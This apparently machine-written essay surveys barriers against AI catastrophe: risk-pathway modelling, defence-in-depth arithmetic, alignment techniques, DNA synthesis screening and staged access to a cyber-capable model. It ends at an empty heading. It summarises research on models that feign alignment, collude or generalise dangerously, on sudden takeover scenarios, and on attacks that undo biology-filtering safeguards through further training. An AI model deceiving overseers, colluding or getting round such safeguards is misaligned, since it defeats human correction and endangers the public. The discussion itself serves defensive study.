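# Combining Technical, Economic and Governance Measures Against AI Catastrophe

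## How a catastrophe unfolds in steps, and what can interrupt it

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that companies train on large amounts of text and other data to write, program, analyse and operate other software in almost any field. Many researchers and some governments fear that such models could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of millions of deaths or a severe disruption of the social and political order. To prevent one, engineers propose safeguards in the models, lawyers and economists propose liability and insurance, and officials propose standards, licences or treaties. These proposals depend on each other, since companies may not install an expensive safeguard unless a law requires it or insurance costs more without it.

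Specialists think the danger is considerable and that the usual remedies would only partly reduce it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about the next five years. Their threshold for catastrophe was lower than the one above, at more than a million deaths, for example, or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21% on average if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. They therefore expected such precautions to remove somewhat less than half of this risk. These figures are beliefs, and each expert had to imagine what the precautions might be.

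### From hazard to harm

A risk pathway is the sequence of steps from a source of danger to the final harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes pathways with three terms from safety engineering standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is an occurrence or change in circumstances through which the hazard causes harm, and a consequence is the event's result. Chin usually treats a model's capability as the hazard, because the same capability can be used for good or bad purposes.

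In an invented example of this scheme, a developer (a company that trains a general-purpose model) produces a model that is unusually good at running industrial control software. A second firm builds it into a product that balances supply and demand on electricity grids, and forty grid operators on one continent buy the product. The hazard is the use of that capability in so many control rooms. The event is an accident during a heatwave, when the model misclassifies a batch of faulty sensor readings as a dangerous surge and disconnects power stations in a dozen countries within a minute. The consequence is a three-week blackout in which water pumps and hospitals stop and several governments lose control of their cities.

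A barrier is any measure, technical or not, that can stop a pathway at a particular step. Several were possible on this pathway. The developer could have tested the model on corrupted readings. The software firm could have capped how much generating capacity the product could disconnect without a person's approval. A regulator could have limited how many operators could rely on one supplier. Even after the blackout begins, generators that can restart without outside power might shorten it from three weeks to a day. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends several ways to draw pathways and their barriers. One is the bow-tie diagram, which has the critical event in the middle, causes and preventive barriers on the left, and consequences and the barriers that limit them on the right.

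A drawn pathway also gives numbers somewhere to go. Touzet and colleagues quote a simple formula from Anna Katariina Wisakanto and her co-workers, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If the capability certainly exists, someone misuses it with probability 20%, and misuse leads to harm 10% of the time, the scenario has a probability of 2%. A barrier that halves any one factor halves that probability. Touzet and colleagues object to treating a model's score on a capability test as a measure of risk, because the score bears only on the first factor and leaves out who the attackers are, what they aim at and how well the target can defend itself.

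Where the barriers can go depends on the danger. Chin examines six pathways: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over an AI system, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. For a biological weapon, there are useful barriers at both ends of the pathway, from limits on the AI design tool to measures that make a pandemic less deadly. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, nearly all the useful barriers come at the beginning, since not much would help afterwards. For gradual loss of control, most of them come later, in how society adapts, because the hazard is an AI that is good at many jobs and most people want such an AI.

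The scheme fits some pathways poorly. Environmental damage accumulates without any single event, and in the pathway to war almost any incident could be the trigger. Chin also sketches only one scenario for each danger and assigns no probabilities. But the main conclusion does not depend on probabilities. Acting on developers is necessary but not sufficient, because several of these pathways include steps that developers do not control.

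### The measures, and who controls them

Barriers come in three kinds. A technical measure changes a model, its safeguards, its security or the systems around it. An economic measure changes what people gain or lose, through liability (a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused), insurance, subsidies, purchasing rules or prices. A governance measure is a law, standard, agreement, audit or institution that sets duties and checks whether they are met. Interrupting one step often takes more than one kind of barrier. The cap on disconnections in the grid example is technical, but the software firm may add it only because an insurer asks for it or a regulator requires it.

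Developers decide what a model learns, which safeguards it has and who may use it. Deployers are the people or organisations that use a model in a product or task. In the example, both the software firm and the grid operators are deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they adapt the model to the settings in which harm occurs. Users know best what they want from the system, but may not know about weaknesses that someone found two firms earlier in the chain. Because no one sees the whole chain, the European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the providers of models, the providers of systems built on them, and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that each of them still depends on information that the others hold.

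Cloud companies and chip makers supply the computing power, and can in principle refuse to. Regulators write rules and inspect, and they may require incident reporting, which means telling an authority or the public when a system has caused harm or nearly done so. Courts decide who pays after an accident. Insurers act earlier, by setting a price and conditions for covering the risk or by declining to cover it.

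Courts and insurers also influence each other. Many existing policies do not mention AI, and according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), courts tend to read ambiguous contracts in the policyholder's favour. An insurer may therefore have to cover AI accidents for which it never charged. Insurers naturally respond by excluding AI altogether, and such exclusions have multiplied as losses mount. This is prudent for the insurer, but it can mean that the only party with a financial reason to inspect the grid operator's control room no longer does so.

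Most of the possible victims have no contract with anyone in the chain, but they can vote, sue and store emergency supplies. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the general public the most exposed to AI risks, and developers and public authorities the most responsible for dealing with them. The study's list of seven kinds of actor has no separate entry for insurers or courts, although the study includes liability and mandatory insurance among the instruments that might better align responsibility with exposure.

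### Defence in depth and its arithmetic

Every barrier fails sometimes, so safety engineers use several, which is called defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as layers of independent technical, organisational and societal safeguards, so that when one fails others can still prevent harm. They compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. The standard picture, from the psychologist James Reason, is a row of Swiss cheese slices in which an accident happens only when the holes line up. Bengio and colleagues expect layering to help mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less against dangers that arise from how society as a whole uses AI. They also found little concrete evidence on how well the societal layers work for AI.

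Layering is appealing because several barriers can be much less likely to all fail than a single barrier is to fail. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent (one failure makes another no more likely), all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one time in a thousand. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten such barriers, which would all fail together one time in ten billion.

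Everything here hangs on the word "independently". A common cause is one condition that weakens several barriers at once. In the grid example it might be a sales deadline, which led the software firm to cut short its tests, loosen the cap on disconnections and skip the training of control-room staff. Suppose that some such condition is present 5% of the time and disables all three barriers whenever it is, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The probability that all three fail is then

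0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

or about 5.1%, some fifty times higher. Almost all of it comes from the first term. A fourth barrier that also fails one time in ten, and that the same condition can also disable, brings the total down only to 5.01%. Put that fourth barrier out of the condition's reach and the total drops to about 0.5%, although the barrier itself is no better made.

Testing the barriers one by one will not reveal that their failures are linked. Each would fail in 14.5% of trials, and an inspector who multiplied the three results would get a joint failure rate of 0.3%, about a seventeenth of the true rate. Touzet and colleagues criticize published estimates of AI risk for tending to overlook this dependence. They discuss several remedies, including Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how much more likely each event becomes when another has happened.

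Software engineers have measured how often separately written programs fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without contacting one another. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed an entrance test and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Systems from different vendors, writing in different programming languages, made the same mistakes, and many of these came from hard or ambiguous passages in the shared specification.

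Redundancy was still worth its small cost. When the programs voted in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average would have fallen below one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that use similar AI models to write software, review it and attack it in tests. Flaws in the models' shared blind spot pass all three stages. Research the paper cites suggests that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make this problem worse.

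### Seven techniques and the price of safety

Dung and Mai asked how much of this affects alignment techniques, the methods that developers use or propose for making a model's aims and conduct acceptable. They chose seven techniques to represent the main families, and seven failure modes, which they define as conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They assessed each pairing of technique and failure mode by argument from the published literature, without running experiments.

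Three of the techniques are closely related. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In the version with AI feedback, another model rates the answers using a written set of rules. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model ends up better than its supervisor. The other four differ more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can solve, and the combined result is used to train the next model. "Scientist AI" is a design for a system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals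 of its own.

Six of the failure modes are technical:

- AI capabilities grow very far or very suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, spoils a model's conduct generally ("emergent misalignment").
- Checking a piece of work turns out to be hardly easier than doing it.
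- A model carries the lessons of its alignment training into new situations in a dangerous way.

The seventh is economic. Developers may be unwilling or unable to bear the "safety tax", which is what they give up to make a system safe, often some of the product's capability.

| Technique | Fails if developers will not pay? | Technical conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | All except collusion |
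| AI feedback | No | All six |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | All six |
| Debate | Unclear | All except early deception |
| Representation engineering | No | Early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Yes | None for certain; capability growth and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | Dangerous generalisation |

The three related techniques fail under nearly the same conditions, so using all of them gives a developer much less than three layers of protection. Representation engineering stands out in the table as cheap, with few weaknesses, and Dung and Mai consider it largely compatible with those three. But the three share both of its weaknesses, early deception and dangerous generalisation, so a developer who combined all four would still be exposed to both. Debate would cover the first, if it proves affordable and can be fitted into present training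 methods. Only Scientist AI escapes the second, and developers have strong commercial reasons to avoid it, because Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future.

The table comes from a self-described exploratory analysis of an incomplete set of techniques and failure modes. It omits monitoring, safety testing and governance controls, which may well fail under other conditions. The table also disagrees with the text in places. For instance, it marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to early deception and collusion, but according to the text, systems trained this way may be prone to both. More fundamentally, the table shows where techniques may share a cause of failure but gives no probabilities, and techniques that share a failure mode need not fail on the same occasion. The least well supported entries are probably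 those for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, whose good marks rest on design alone because no one had applied either to a leading model.

Most of these doubts don't apply to the economic column, because it concerns what companies choose to build. That column also affects how to rate everything else in the table. Engineers normally ask how often a safeguard fails once it is in place, but a catastrophe can also happen because nobody installed the safeguard. If a technique fails one time in a hundred when used, and half of all developers skip it because it would put them behind their competitors, its real failure rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50.5%. Making the technique ten times more reliable lowers that to 50.05%. A subsidy, a purchasing rule or a legal duty that left only one developer in ten without it would lower the rate to about 11%, with no improvement in the engineering. Dung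 and Mai similarly suggest that publicly financed projects, which are under less pressure to keep up with rivals, may be better placed to develop the expensive techniques, and they call political action central to making developers willing and able to pay.

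## Biological weapons: from the AI model to the DNA order

Some people fear AI will multiply the number of people who know how to make a biological weapon. In Chin's scheme, the hazard is a model's biological capability, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. An attacker has to obtain materials and do laboratory work before releasing the agent, so people outside the AI industry also have chances to intervene.

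| Step | Main barriers | Who runs them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker asks a model for help | Capability tests, filtered training data, refusals, monitoring, customer checks | AI developers | AI developers |
| The attacker orders synthetic DNA | Checks on the customer and on the sequence | DNA sellers and suppliers of screening software | Sellers and, through prices, their customers |
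| The attacker produces the agent | Controls on live pathogens, DNA-printing machines and laboratories for hire | Laboratories, manufacturers, border agents | Laboratories, manufacturers, taxpayers |
| The attacker releases it | Detection, hospitals, vaccines | Health authorities | Mostly taxpayers |

### Help from a model

By 2025, the leading developers no longer dismissed the danger. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology.

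Experimental evidence from the same year was less alarming. The organisation Active Site ran the largest randomised trial of its kind, in which 153 biology novices did eight weeks of laboratory work, some with access to language models and some without. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the American think tank IFP, reports that the models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to synthesise a virus, but that participants who had them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped pay for the trial, wrote the essay, and they would bet that this is the last null result of its kind. The models dated from mid-2025 and later ones are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works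 on nuclear and biological dangers, writes that AI now beats many PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory skills.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, monitor what they ask and block dangerous answers. It can do none of this once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download and alter them. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so a capability that one company restricts may be free to download a year later.

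For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues looked for a safeguard that would keep working when strangers control the model. To test whether a model that had never been trained on text about dangerous biology would be harder to misuse, they trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text. For the others, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the two-stage version, a small AI classifier then checked the flagged documents and chose which to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main body of text. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

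The researchers tested the models on harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

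The researchers then simulated an attack by further training the models on the kind of biology papers the filter was meant to exclude. Existing safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, a more than tenfold improvement over the other safeguards tested.

An attacker can get around filtering by supplying the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave a filtered model the abstract of a relevant paper, it answered questions about the paper well. They therefore added circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. Without filtering, however, further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid the circuit breaking.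 The combination withstood more kinds of attack than either safeguard alone, including prompts padded with worked examples and direct interference with the model's internal activity.

No model withstood an attacker who first retrained it and then gave it the papers. Multiplying the failure rates of independent barriers assumes that they fail by chance, but an attacker can defeat each one deliberately. Combining the two safeguards therefore helps a good deal against someone who tries one kind of attack, but much less against someone who has read the study and knows to use both. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person able to find the right papers could also read them unaided, so the model adds less for such an attacker. Their models were also small and answered factual questions. A much stronger model might work out some of what the filter had removed from its knowledge of general biology.

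The safety tax, in Dung and Mai's terms, looks low, at least in computing power, but it is higher in lost biological knowledge. In the last phase of training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keyword list had caught, which suggests that filtering by keywords alone discards a lot of harmless science. For models that stay on a company's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withholding the sensitive material by default and letting trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. The safeguard would then depend on how well the developer knows its customers, which is also the main difficulty for DNA sellers.

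### What a DNA seller can check

Biologists routinely order DNA online, and an attacker who wants to engineer a pandemic pathogen would almost always need some too. Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged the DNA order the most promising. An order shows who the customer is and what they want to make. About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

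Checking the sequence means comparing it with those of known pathogens and toxins. Free software does this quickly, and IFP says no seller can credibly call it too expensive. Checking the customer costs more, because someone has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. A study cited by IFP put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so the human check adds between 7% and 20% to a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2%.

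Comparison with known sequences can miss dangerous proteins that have been redesigned with AI tools. The new sequence looks unfamiliar, but the protein may still act the same way in the body. A 2025 study in *Science*, by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues from DNA companies and screening organisations, found that design tools from around 2023 could already disguise sequences of concern well enough to get them past screening software. The suppliers have since patched the software.

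The disguise may also stop a protein from working. When researchers rewrote a few harmless proteins in a similar way and made them in the laboratory, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. IFP concludes that AI-assisted evasion is not yet the most urgent problem, since an attacker has no need to disguise an order from a seller that doesn't screen it. But IFP would not count on this margin of safety lasting.

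The patches deal with altered versions of known dangers. Sellers have no common method for handling orders that resemble nothing in nature, and NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* describes their present practice as a patchwork of case-by-case decisions. In 2025 researchers used an AI model called Evo 2 to design working viruses that infect bacteria, some different enough from known viruses to count as new species. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect that policies built on fixed lists may quickly become obsolete. They prefer standards based on what a sequence can do, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing tests.

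### The law at the end of 2026

American rules on DNA screening apply through federal research funding. A 2024 federal framework required scientists with government grants to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screened, but it relied on the sellers' own statements that they did. In later undercover tests, some of these sellers screened badly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement framework within 90 days, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

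Anyone who receives federal funds for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, a new synthesiser may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

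The policy requires NIST to write the standards and test the screeners, but only if funding is available. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, doubts that the money will arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage by *Science*. A future administration could also revise the policy, since Congress did not pass it.

Private buyers lie outside the policy altogether. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bipartisan bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer, as it explained a week after the policy came out in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone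 else?*

Britain has had screening guidance for all sellers and users since October 2024. Its main terms, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, are that sellers should verify every customer's identity and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The government has named mandatory screening as a priority, but Mehta and Hopkins still listed the guidance as voluntary in October 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit the companies, and fines could reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the Act in 2027. Until one of these proposals becomes law, none of the three imposes a general duty on sellers to screen private customers' orders.

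### Careful sellers and choosy attackers

A DNA seller that screens its orders pays the full cost, but almost all of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been infected. Sellers also see little risk to themselves, because no one is known to have built a weapon from synthetic DNA, and investigators would struggle to trace one to the seller without good records. A competitor that skips the checks can deliver sooner and charge less. Beal and Alexanian call this a collective action problem in a paper summarised in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026). Sellers that wanted to screen formed a consortium with a common protocol, but slides by Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, give it only 40 members.

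The share of DNA sales that is screened can overstate the share of dangerous orders that would be checked, because attackers choose their seller. If ten large firms made 80% of sales and screened their orders, but the other 190 firms did not screen, an attacker who knew the market would go to one of the 190. Real markets are somewhat like this. By 2024, major sellers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so unevenly.

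IFP's target is therefore for more than 80% of companies, whatever their size, to screen orders by 2030. It argues that partial screening can still deter attackers, contrary to the common view that a single careless seller undoes the work of the rest. An attacker who cannot tell which sellers screen risks a visit from the police with any order. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars carried one.

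IFP tested this idea with a model that follows an attacker from one attempt to the next. A reduced version, with invented numbers, shows what the argument depends on. Say that 80% of sellers screen and that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a seller at random succeeds with probability

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

If nothing happens after a refusal the attacker can try again, and over five attempts the chance of success rises to 81%. Now suppose that half of all refusals end the plot, because the seller reports the order and the police act on it, or because the attacker loses heart. The chance of ever succeeding is then

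0.28 / (1 − 0.72 × 0.5) = 0.4375

or about 44%. With only 20% of sellers screening, the same calculation gives 90%. An attacker who knows which sellers don't screen succeeds every time in all of these cases.

IFP's full model has the same shape. Going from 10% to 20% coverage adds almost no benefit, and the benefit grows quickly only beyond 50 or 60%. The model is weakest on deterrence. A car thief steals repeatedly and risks being caught each time, whereas someone planning a single attack may be willing to take that risk once. It is hard to know how easy such people are to deter, because there have been so few of them.

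Even sellers that screen diligently may miss a dangerous order if the buyer splits it among several companies. For this reason, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticises the American policy for exempting pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. To detect split orders, the companies would have to pool order information. According to IFP, work on a shared clearinghouse has only begun.

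### Purchasing rules, mandates and insurance

The American policy is an economic measure as much as a legal one, because it gives complying sellers access to customers with government money. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign companies also have a reason to comply. According to IFP, at least one German seller adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

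Purchasing rules, however, bind scientists with federal grants, who are mostly not the people to worry about. The rules reach an attacker only if sellers that set up screening use it for all customers. NTI notes that many sellers may do so but that nothing requires it, and that companies with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

The rules also reduce the uncertainty on which IFP's argument depends. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the US health department will publish a list of approved suppliers so that scientists know where they may buy. Five months before the policy appeared, IFP had warned against public lists of sellers that screen, because they show an attacker which sellers to avoid. The list is an imperfect guide for attackers because some unlisted companies also screen, but it becomes more useful to them as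 fewer of those companies do so.

A mandate for the whole market would remove this conflict and stop careless sellers from undercutting careful ones. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for one in an open letter, together with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies give up little by supporting a duty that falls on another industry. The manufacturers' signatures are better evidence that the burden is bearable, although firms that already screen would also gain if their cheaper rivals had to do the same. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies cope with regulation more easily than small ones, and hope that public standards and a competitive market in screening services will keep the market open to smaller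 firms.

US and EU screening laws will fall well short of the target unless many companies elsewhere screen voluntarily. American and EU companies together make up only 36% of gene-length sellers, which is below the range where IFP's model begins to show much benefit. Adding Chinese companies brings the share to about 70%. China does not require screening, though two of its major sellers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the consortium and say they screen.

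Scientists have reason to complain about the paperwork. Esvelt expects the new policy to create much more work for biosafety officers, the staff who oversee dangerous materials at research institutions. A researcher who orders from three companies has to prove their own legitimacy to each one, and a seller that screens too cautiously delays harmless work and loses customers. But a British analysis cited by IFP found that mandatory screening would return £3.50 to society for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on how often engineered pandemics would occur without mandatory screening, and there is no record from which to estimate that. The direct costs are better known and are small. Delay is probably the more serious objection, especially for a small laboratory.

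Sentinel Bio supports work on a credential that researchers would earn once and then use with every DNA seller and AI platform. This would spare honest users most repeat checks, and it could reveal suspicious behaviour across companies that no single company would notice. It would also create a common cause of failure, since a stolen or wrongly issued credential might give access to both the restricted biology model and the DNA catalogue.

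Insurance is the least developed remedy. In *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (October 2026), NTI asked who is best placed to prevent harm when one company supplies the AI model, another makes the DNA and a third runs the experiment, and who should pay if they fail. As elsewhere in the AI supply chain, each company sees only part of the work. An infection can also cross borders and keep spreading after the laboratory has shut down the experiment, so it is unclear which courts and insurance policies apply. An earlier NTI proposal would set insurance standards for each area of life-science research, based on an agreed way of assessing the risks.

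Liability insurance could work for accidents, because an insurer can inspect a laboratory and raise its premium. A deliberate attack is harder to insure against, because the attacker buys no policy and a seller that nobody can trace has no claim to fear. The record-keeping rule in the American policy could make sellers easier to trace, since investigators could search eight years of orders. Sellers would then have some reason to fear liability, though a pandemic would still cost far more than any seller or its insurer could pay.

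### After the DNA arrives

An attacker with the right DNA still has to turn it into a working agent, and the Active Site trial suggests that novices found this difficult even with a model's help. Some attackers could avoid the DNA order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and IFP considers securing collections of live pathogens about as important as securing DNA sales. IFP also wants controls on laboratories that do experiments for hire, including automated ones that customers operate over the internet.

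A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without ordering it from a seller. The American policy covers new machines, but Gronvall notes that many older ones remain in use and that manufacturers are not required to buy them back. IFP knows of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines, although building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of devices later. Border control offers another chance to intercept dangerous material. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that American border agents can seize a suspect sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

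If all these measures fail, the remaining defence is to detect the outbreak early and treat it. Gronvall calls DNA screening only one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Unlike all the earlier barriers, these do not depend on which model the attacker used or which seller they chose. But they are slow. Even in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. IFP therefore presents screening as a way to gain time while governments build up medical defences. The same vaccines and hospitals are useful in natural epidemics, so governments can justify paying for them without first settling how likely a deliberate attack is.

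## Cyberattacks: restricting a model while defenders repair their systems

IFP defends DNA screening partly because it gives governments time to build up medical defences. The American AI company Anthropic made much the same argument about software in April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash, spy on or take over a computer. Anthropic first offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, rather than putting it on general sale, so that these organisations could repair their flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

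In Chin's terms, the hazard is this skill, the event is an attack on software that many people depend on, and the consequence could be a long failure of electricity, payments or hospitals. Attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw first. This makes it hard to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, because a model that cannot find flaws is of little use to the people who repair them. Anthropic therefore relied on checking who the user was. The second barrier on this pathway is the repair itself, which is mostly done by people outside Anthropic.

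### Who could use Mythos, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme and described some of the flaws the model had found early on. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The eleven launch partners were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and CrowdStrike, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to foundations that support open-source software.

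Access widened in steps over the next seven months:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview, at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output once the credits ran out |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview, if they met Anthropic's security requirements |
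| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards |
| 21 August | Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Mythos 5 scans of their own code, without direct access to the model |
| 6 October | Security professionals who passed vetting, including individuals | Mythos 5.1, with three levels of access |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Mythos 5.2, from $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output |

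For the June expansion, Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would affect many others. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms of access. The lowest level is open to individuals, such as people who maintain open-source software, and covers defensive work like analysing malicious programs and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Only organisations can apply for the second level, which allows them to simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test. The third is for testing the most critical systems, such as power grids and the systems that transfer money between banks,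 and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Applicants must prove their identity and state that they follow certain security practices, such as replacing their access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic normally keeps records of what users do with the model, and can withdraw access if it sees them breaking its policies.

The generally available Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model and price as the restricted Mythos 5.2, but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when these safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. Anyone who gets past the safeguards therefore reaches the restricted model. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a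 week later. Anthropic said that it had set the safeguards conservatively, so that they sometimes blocked harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure describes the inconvenience to users but doesn't show how many attackers get through.

### Lead time and repair time

Restricting a model gains time only until attackers can use a comparable one. Suppose this takes six months, and a flaw takes nine months to repair: one to find and confirm it, two to write a patch (a correction to the software) and six for users to install the patch. Attackers then have three months to find the flaw while many users still have it. If Anthropic had released its model to everyone at the start, attackers would have had nine months. But if defenders spend the first five months on other things, the exposure lasts eight months, only one month less than with no restriction.

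A better model mainly shortens the first stage. If it finds and confirms the flaw in a day, the exposure falls from three months to about two. Halving the time users take to install the patch would remove the exposure.

Repairs also take longer when many flaws are reported at once. A maintainer who can repair ten a month and receives a hundred reports reaches the last one in the tenth month. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it 90 days later, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. This deadline puts pressure on slow software companies, but it would reveal about seventy flaws that this maintainer had not yet patched.

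### How long the lead lasted

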